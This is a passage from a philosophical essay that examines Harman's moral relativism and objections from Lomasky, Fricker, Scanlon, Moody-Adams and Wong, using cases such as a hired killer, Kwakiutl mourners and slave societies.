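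The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Harman assumed in 1975 without arguing for it. Followers of Kant reject this step because they think reason alone can give everyone a motive to respect other people. Harman defended this step more fully in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), arguing that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because of ignorance, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as irrationality or mental illness. So a killer who is confused still has a duty not to kill. But Harman suspected that some professional criminals know all the relevant facts, reason perfectly well, and still have no qualms about killing for gain.

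Harman contrasted moral demands with legal ones, which apply to everyone in a territory whether or not they have any reason to comply. The court in *Regina v Adebolajo* could therefore ignore the killer's allegiance. He thought morality could not work this way, because a moral demand has to be acceptable to the person it applies to.

### Duty without a motive

William Frankena had distinguished reasons that motivate someone from reasons that justify an act. On this view, the employee may have a justifying reason to spare Ortcutt even though nothing moves him to do so. Harman replied that nobody had shown that "reason" has these two senses. He also thought the distinction was circular. If a justifying reason is a reason to think that one ought to do something, and thinking that one ought to do it is thinking that one has a reason to do it, then the idea of a justifying reason is explained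 in terms of having a reason.

Circularity is a problem for that definition, but the definition isn't necessary. Scanlon, who treats claims about reasons as basic, can say that Ortcutt's wish to live is a reason for the employee to spare him, and that the employee ignores it. Harman is right that telling the employee this would have no effect, but people often fail to respond to reasons they have.

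Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), argues that telling the gangster he ought not to kill is pointless rather than senseless. Telling a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian would be senseless, because a car cannot respond to any reason. The gangster can respond to reasons. If told, "You ought to kill Ortcutt, so go and get it over with," he would understand and agree, and might even work with more enthusiasm. If that remark makes sense, its denial should too.

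Lomasky also imagines discussing the case with a third person, an ardent Kantian who is appalled by the murder but worries that the gangster has promised to carry it out. There would be a point in telling her that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt. Harman could answer that "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense only because it appeals to the gang's own agreement. But, as Lomasky says, Harman used our sense of what sounds odd to support his theory, so he cannot use the theory to dismiss examples that sound normal.

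Lomasky also has a simpler explanation of the Hitler example. If he watched a friend run over a pedestrian and calmly remarked that obliterating pedestrians is wrong, his remark would be true but ludicrous. "It was wrong of Hitler" may sound feeble for the same reason. Miranda Fricker, in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, thinks Hitler is exactly the sort of person we can judge morally, and that a morality that does not apply to evil people is no morality at all. She suggests a revision under which a duty applies to someone if the relevant moral ideas were available in that person's society. Hitler had heard the usual precepts against hatred and mass murder, so he would be answerable for ignoring them. Her revision would probably cover the gangster too, unless the "family" had kept him from hearing other people's views. But Harman could not adopt it without giving up the link between duties and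 a person's own motives.

Children present another difficulty for Harman's theory. Parents tell a small boy that he ought not to hit his sister before he cares about the reason, and partly to make him care. Harman noticed this and said that parents sometimes pretend that a child is already sensitive to moral considerations. That is a strained account of what most parents think they are doing, but it fits his theory.

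### Why harming seems worse than failing to help

Harman's best evidence for a tacit agreement is that most people put the duty not to harm others well above the duty to help them. For example, they think that a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others who need organs. This is odd if morality grows out of sympathy, because one would expect more sympathy for five people than for one.

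If morality is instead a compromise between people of different wealth and strength, they will settle on a firm ban on harm and a much weaker duty to help. Everyone benefits if all of them try not to harm each other, but a strong duty to help would mainly benefit the poor and the weak, while the rich and the strong would do most of the helping. They don't need to negotiate this compromise, because people gradually adjust their intentions to what they find others will accept. Harman stresses that he is explaining this feature of morality, not endorsing it.

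Christopher New objected that the bargain might not have this result, because not everyone gains from a ban on harm. A strong, poor man has little to fear from a weak, rich neighbour and could take his property. Harman answered that the rich can afford armies. Lomasky replied in *Relativism and Rights* (1980) that the poor also have strength in numbers, so the terms of the bargain would vary with the balance of power between classes. He also asked why the bargainers would count killing infants as a serious harm, since infants are in "a notoriously poor bargaining position".

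The doctor's case may even count against Harman. As Lomasky notes, rich and poor people are about equally likely to need a new organ. Suppose six people know that five of them will die of organ failure unless a doctor kills the sixth, but do not know which one will be healthy. Each has a five in six chance of dying if they forbid the killing and a one in six chance if they allow it, so self-interested people would allow it. In real life, organ failure is much rarer, and many people would be afraid to see a doctor if such killings were allowed, so people may still be better off with a ban. But then fear of doctors explains the ban, rather than differences in wealth and strength.

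Lomasky also doubts that rich people would accept even a weak duty to help, since they would nearly always be the ones giving. Harman could reply that the rich need the poor to respect the ban on harm and may have to offer something in return. This is plausible mainly where the poor can cause trouble.

Lomasky takes a rival explanation from Locke. If each person has a life of his or her own to lead, other people must not interfere with it. People can plan ahead to avoid harming anyone, because there are only so many ways to do harm. A strong duty to help would leave them always on call for strangers' projects, unable to predict when they would be needed. So someone who values individual lives has good reason to accept a strong ban on harm but only a modest duty to help. Lomasky admits that he has sketched this theory without proving it, but it explains the same facts, so they do not favour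 relativism.

Harman thought his theory also explained why people regard the right to defend one's own life as inalienable. He argued that you cannot now sincerely intend to let your society kill you, because you know you would resist when the time came. This may be true of most people, but Socrates drank the hemlock when he could have escaped his death sentence.

### Do the bargainers already have values?

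Lomasky suspects, though he admits he cannot prove it, that explaining morality as the result of a bargain assumes the morality it is supposed to explain. Real people come to any negotiation with convictions about what is fair, and they try to get these into the agreement. If all morality comes from bargaining, we need to understand how people with no moral beliefs could have settled on a moral code.

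Harman can fairly reply that people can coordinate without moral beliefs. In Hume's example, two men rowing a boat keep time with each other without having promised anything. Each needs only to want to cross the water and to expect the other to keep rowing.

A related objection is that agreements made under threat do not bind anyone, which seems to be a moral principle that comes before any agreement. Harman answers that this principle is about promises and contracts, and that people have tacitly agreed on it too. But in a group without this understanding, weaker members could not say that they had been wrongly forced into the terms, and could only stop intending to keep them.

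People might also lose respect for the rules once they learned where the rules came from. Lomasky thinks that if the duty to help is weak only because the rich would not agree to a stronger one, a person who finds this out will no longer believe that harming is really worse than failing to help. Harman replied that this objection assumes relativism is false, since a relativist never expected morality to have any other source. Lomasky then called the reply circular, because Harman was using people's ordinary convictions as evidence for relativism. The discovery does more damage to the weak duty to help than to the ban on killing, because the poor might now demand more help but would have no reason to want less protection from murder.

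Fricker's more basic objection is that moral argument is not bargaining. Someone who argues for justice may be defending her own interests, but she can defend other people's in the same terms. Many campaigners against slavery had nothing to gain from its abolition. Harman can describe their arguments as attempts to make a group's principles more coherent, but that is already very different from bargaining.

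### People outside the agreement

Harman says that people who do not share a group's intentions are outside its agreement and may, in extreme cases, be outlaws or enemies. This sounds like Hobbes, but Harman adds that the agreement may limit what members can do to outsiders. If the members all intend to respect human life wherever they find it, it would be wrong of any of them to kill a foreigner, even one who had never heard of the agreement.

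The theory deals well with secrecy. If the walker shares his neighbours' intention not to kill, it is wrong of him to kill the hermit even deep in the forest, because his duty comes from his intentions and not from what others can discover. If he never shared that intention, or has come to despise everyone outside his own family, Harman has to treat him like the gangster.

Outsiders' protection therefore depends on what the killer intends. Harman thinks a desire for coherence tends to widen this protection over time. It seems arbitrary to refrain from cruelty to people but not to animals, so many people come to oppose both, although nobody has made an agreement with animals. He thinks similar pressure helped change attitudes to foreigners and to infanticide. But he admits that the desire for coherence competes with habit and self-interest, and that this is why people's concern for animals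 is so weak and wavering. A foreigner with no power might have to depend on concern that is just as unreliable.

Harman also claimed, in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980), that relativism is the only plausible foundation for natural rights, which he defined as rights people have simply because they are people. Lomasky answers that relativism and natural rights are incompatible. If Ortcutt's right not to be killed depends on an agreement, being a person is not enough to give him that right. Even if every group in the world happened to agree on such a right, people would have it because of those agreements.

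### Benedict's mourners

The group that shares one of Harman's agreements might be a nation, a gang, or even one person, such as a pacifist who thinks it would be wrong for him to fight but does not say the same of anyone else. Cultural relativists tie right and wrong to the norms of a whole culture.

Many relativist arguments start from the variety of customs. Fricker retells a story from Herodotus in which Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks how much money they would take to eat their dead fathers' bodies. They said that no amount would persuade them. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, how much they would take to burn them, and they cried out in horror. One could say that these funeral customs were different ways of honouring parents. It is harder to say anything like that about the Kwakiutl mourners Ruth Benedict describes, who killed nine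 sleeping people after a chief's sister and her daughter died.

In Benedict's telling, the chief asked his people whether he or someone else should wail, they answered that others should, and the raid followed. She remarks that an American who felt good after such a killing would be definitely abnormal, whereas people on the Northwest Coast favoured those who did. *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934) describes the opposite case, a man among the Dobuans of Melanesia whose neighbours thought him crazy because he was cheerful and liked to help. For Benedict, morality is just "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

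This may be roughly right as a description of positive morality, but an account of what makes killing wrong has to specify whose habits count. The seven men and two children also belonged to a community, which presumably did not approve of their deaths. Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, uses David Lyons's distinction between relativism based on the norms of the agent's group and relativism based on the norms of the group of the person judging. If the raiders' norms decide, the killings were right and the victims' families were mistaken to condemn them. If each speaker's norms decide, the raiders were correct to call the killings right and the families were correct to call them wrong, which makes it hard to see what they disagreed about.

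Harman faced this last problem when he restated his theory in 1996, saying that moral judgments are true or false only in relation to a "moral framework", just as motion is relative to a frame of reference. Stephen Darwall objected that people do not treat their values as they treat their position in space. Someone who accepts that killing strangers is wrong thinks it is simply wrong, not just wrong from where she stands. *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, a seminar note, raises a similar difficulty about Harman's claim that no framework is true. On the simplest theory of truth, "killing strangers is wrong" is true if and only if killing strangers is wrong, so anyone who accepts the principle must also accept that it is true. Harman can avoid this by adopting a richer theory of truth, but he would have to explain what that theory is.

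### The reformer's mistake

If a culture's approval makes a practice right, then a reformer in that culture who condemns the practice is mistaken by definition. This would include an abolitionist in a slaveholding society, or a Kwakiutl who refused to join the raid because the sleepers had done nothing. If the reformers later changed their culture's view, the practice would become wrong, but their earlier condemnation would still have been mistaken.

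A relativist can reply that cultures have deeper principles as well as customs, and that reformers usually appeal to those principles. Harman develops this reply with two imaginary slave societies. In the first, everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves, but other parts of their shared understanding imply that nobody should own another person. A myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. Relative to that society's own understanding, the owners ought to free their slaves, and a reformer who says so is right even if nobody yet agrees.

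In the second society, nothing in the shared understanding counts against slavery. Harman says we can still call the society unjust, but it would be inappropriate to say that it was morally wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He thinks such a society is unlikely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free. Even so, habit and self-interest might outweigh the arbitrariness and leave the owners with no sufficient reason to change. He adds that slaves, unlike animals, can organize and threaten to rebel, which may make it rational for their owners to reach a new understanding that includes them.

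This is probably how some reforms have happened. But it means the owners' duty depends on whether the slaves can frighten them. A reformer who speaks for people too few or too weak to rebel may have nothing to appeal to except consistency, and the owners can be consistent by deciding that only their own kind matters.

### Cultures that never agreed

Michele Moody-Adams, an American philosopher, thinks relativists wrongly picture cultures as isolated and unanimous. Fricker explains this argument through *tsujigiri*, a custom in which medieval samurai are said to have tested a new sword by trying to cut a passer-by in half with one stroke. Mary Midgley had pointed out that calling this right for a samurai, whatever we think of it now, assumes that everyone in Japan approved, including the passers-by. Moody-Adams agrees, and adds that even traditional societies leave room for people to criticize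 their customs. Japan's rulers banned the practice early in the seventeenth century.

Neil Levy concludes that this kind of relativism politically favors the strong over the weak, because it lets the samurai decide what counts as morality for everyone. Fricker offers a more familiar comparison with the Sicilian mafia, arguing that nobody supposes its killings are right within a "mafia moral culture" to which its victims also belong.

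Benedict's own example looks less uniform on closer study. *The Kwakiutl Indians*, an article in the journal *Anthropologica*, reports Margaret Mead's observation that the furious competition was mainly among the ranking chiefs, while people within a household cooperated. A story about how a chief avenged his sister may therefore be weak evidence of what lower-ranking people thought of his revenge.

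Moody-Adams's argument gives strong support to dissenters and weak people inside a society, who are among those whose views relativists leave out, but it gives less to foreigners. The passer-by lived in the same country as the samurai and could have objected in terms they both understood, whereas the people the Kwakiutl killed were outside the raiders' group. Members of a group could disagree about everything else and still agree that they may kill strangers, because none of the people who would object belong to the group.

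Bernard Williams defended a narrower relativism. He thought it pointless to judge the outlook of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai right or wrong, because nobody today could adopt either way of life. This "relativism of distance" does not exempt killers alive today from judgment, since Williams held that all present-day cultures are in real contact with one another. He also made an exception for judgments about justice. Fricker objects that we judge the past partly to understand it, not only to decide how to live.

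### Wong and the limits on sound moralities

David Wong, an American philosopher, tries to keep what is attractive in relativism without accepting that anything goes. A review of *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes his "pluralistic relativism" as the view that there are many true moralities, but that human nature and circumstances limit what a true morality can be. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong argues that this view is part of the best explanation of the most difficult moral disagreements. His main example is the contrast between traditions that put relationships and community first and those that prioritize individual rights and autonomy. He thinks people developed moralities to cooperate and to bring some order to their own conflicting motives, and that more than one morality can do this well.

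Fricker sets out the limits in Wong's 2006 book. A sound morality must restrain people's selfish drives enough for them to live together, require them to return good for good, and strike some balance between concern for oneself and concern for others. Its norms must be justifiable to the people they govern, including the worst off, without relying on falsehoods. It must also value what Wong calls "accommodation", a commitment to constructive and non-coercive relations with people whose ethical beliefs conflict with one's own.

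Wong's accommodation protects nonconformists much better than Devlin's limits of tolerance, because Wong expects serious disagreement in any complex society and wants people to live with it. The need for cooperation also rules out a morality that lets members kill each other at will. But cooperation alone does not require fair treatment, as Fricker shows with the example of women in nineteenth-century Britain. They could not vote and had fewer legal rights than men, yet men and women cooperated a great deal and society worked well enough. The arrangement instead fails the requirement to justify norms to the people they govern.

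It is much less clear whether these limits protect strangers. A band of raiders can share food, return favours and settle its quarrels, and living on what it takes from other people can help it do so. Under a rule of returning good for good, a stranger who has never helped the raiders has no claim on them. Sturgeon reads Wong's earlier work as accepting this. On that reading, a morality that excludes outsiders is inadequate if they can make trouble about it, because it then fails to settle conflicts, but there is no objective way to fault one that ignores "outsiders who cannot fight back".

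Wong's later requirement of justification does not close the gap, because it covers only the people whom a morality governs. The sleeping family does not live under the raiders' norms, so the raiders need not justify those norms to them. Wong could extend the requirement to everyone whom the norms affect. The raiders would then have to justify their practice to the family, which they plainly couldn't do. But the extended requirement, not the need for cooperation, would then be what protects strangers. Fricker already considers the narrower version a strong liberal condition that does not follow from the need to cooperate, and thinks Wong should defend it independently. A relativist who adopted the wider version would be close to contractualism, at least about killing.

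### What the killer accepted and what the victim could refuse

Harman and Scanlon both connect morality with agreement, but they look at different people to decide whether the employee has a duty to spare Ortcutt. Harman asks what the employee has accepted, or would accept if he were informed and rational, and finds no duty. Scanlon asks whether Ortcutt could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the killing, and finds a duty because Ortcutt would lose his life while the employee would lose only his fee.

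The difference matters most when a killer's attitude towards other people changes. Suppose a man shares his neighbours' intention not to kill, then joins a gang and gradually stops caring about anyone outside it. For a while, Harman can say that it would be wrong of him to shoot a bank manager. Once the man does not care about outsiders at all, and this is not due to confusion or a factual mistake, Harman can no longer say so, which means the man has escaped the duty by becoming more dangerous. Scanlon avoids this problem because changes in the killer's feelings do not weaken the victim's objection.

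Harman would reply that Scanlon is crediting the gangster with a reason unconnected to anything he wants. Examples about what sounds odd will not settle this underlying disagreement about reasons. But someone who shares Harman's view of reasons can still hold that Ortcutt has a complaint. Harman says that the killing would be wrong and that the killer would be a criminal, and he does not derive these judgments from any agreement the killer has made. If the killing is wrong because of what it does to Ortcutt, then Ortcutt has a complaint against his killer, whatever the killer has agreed to.
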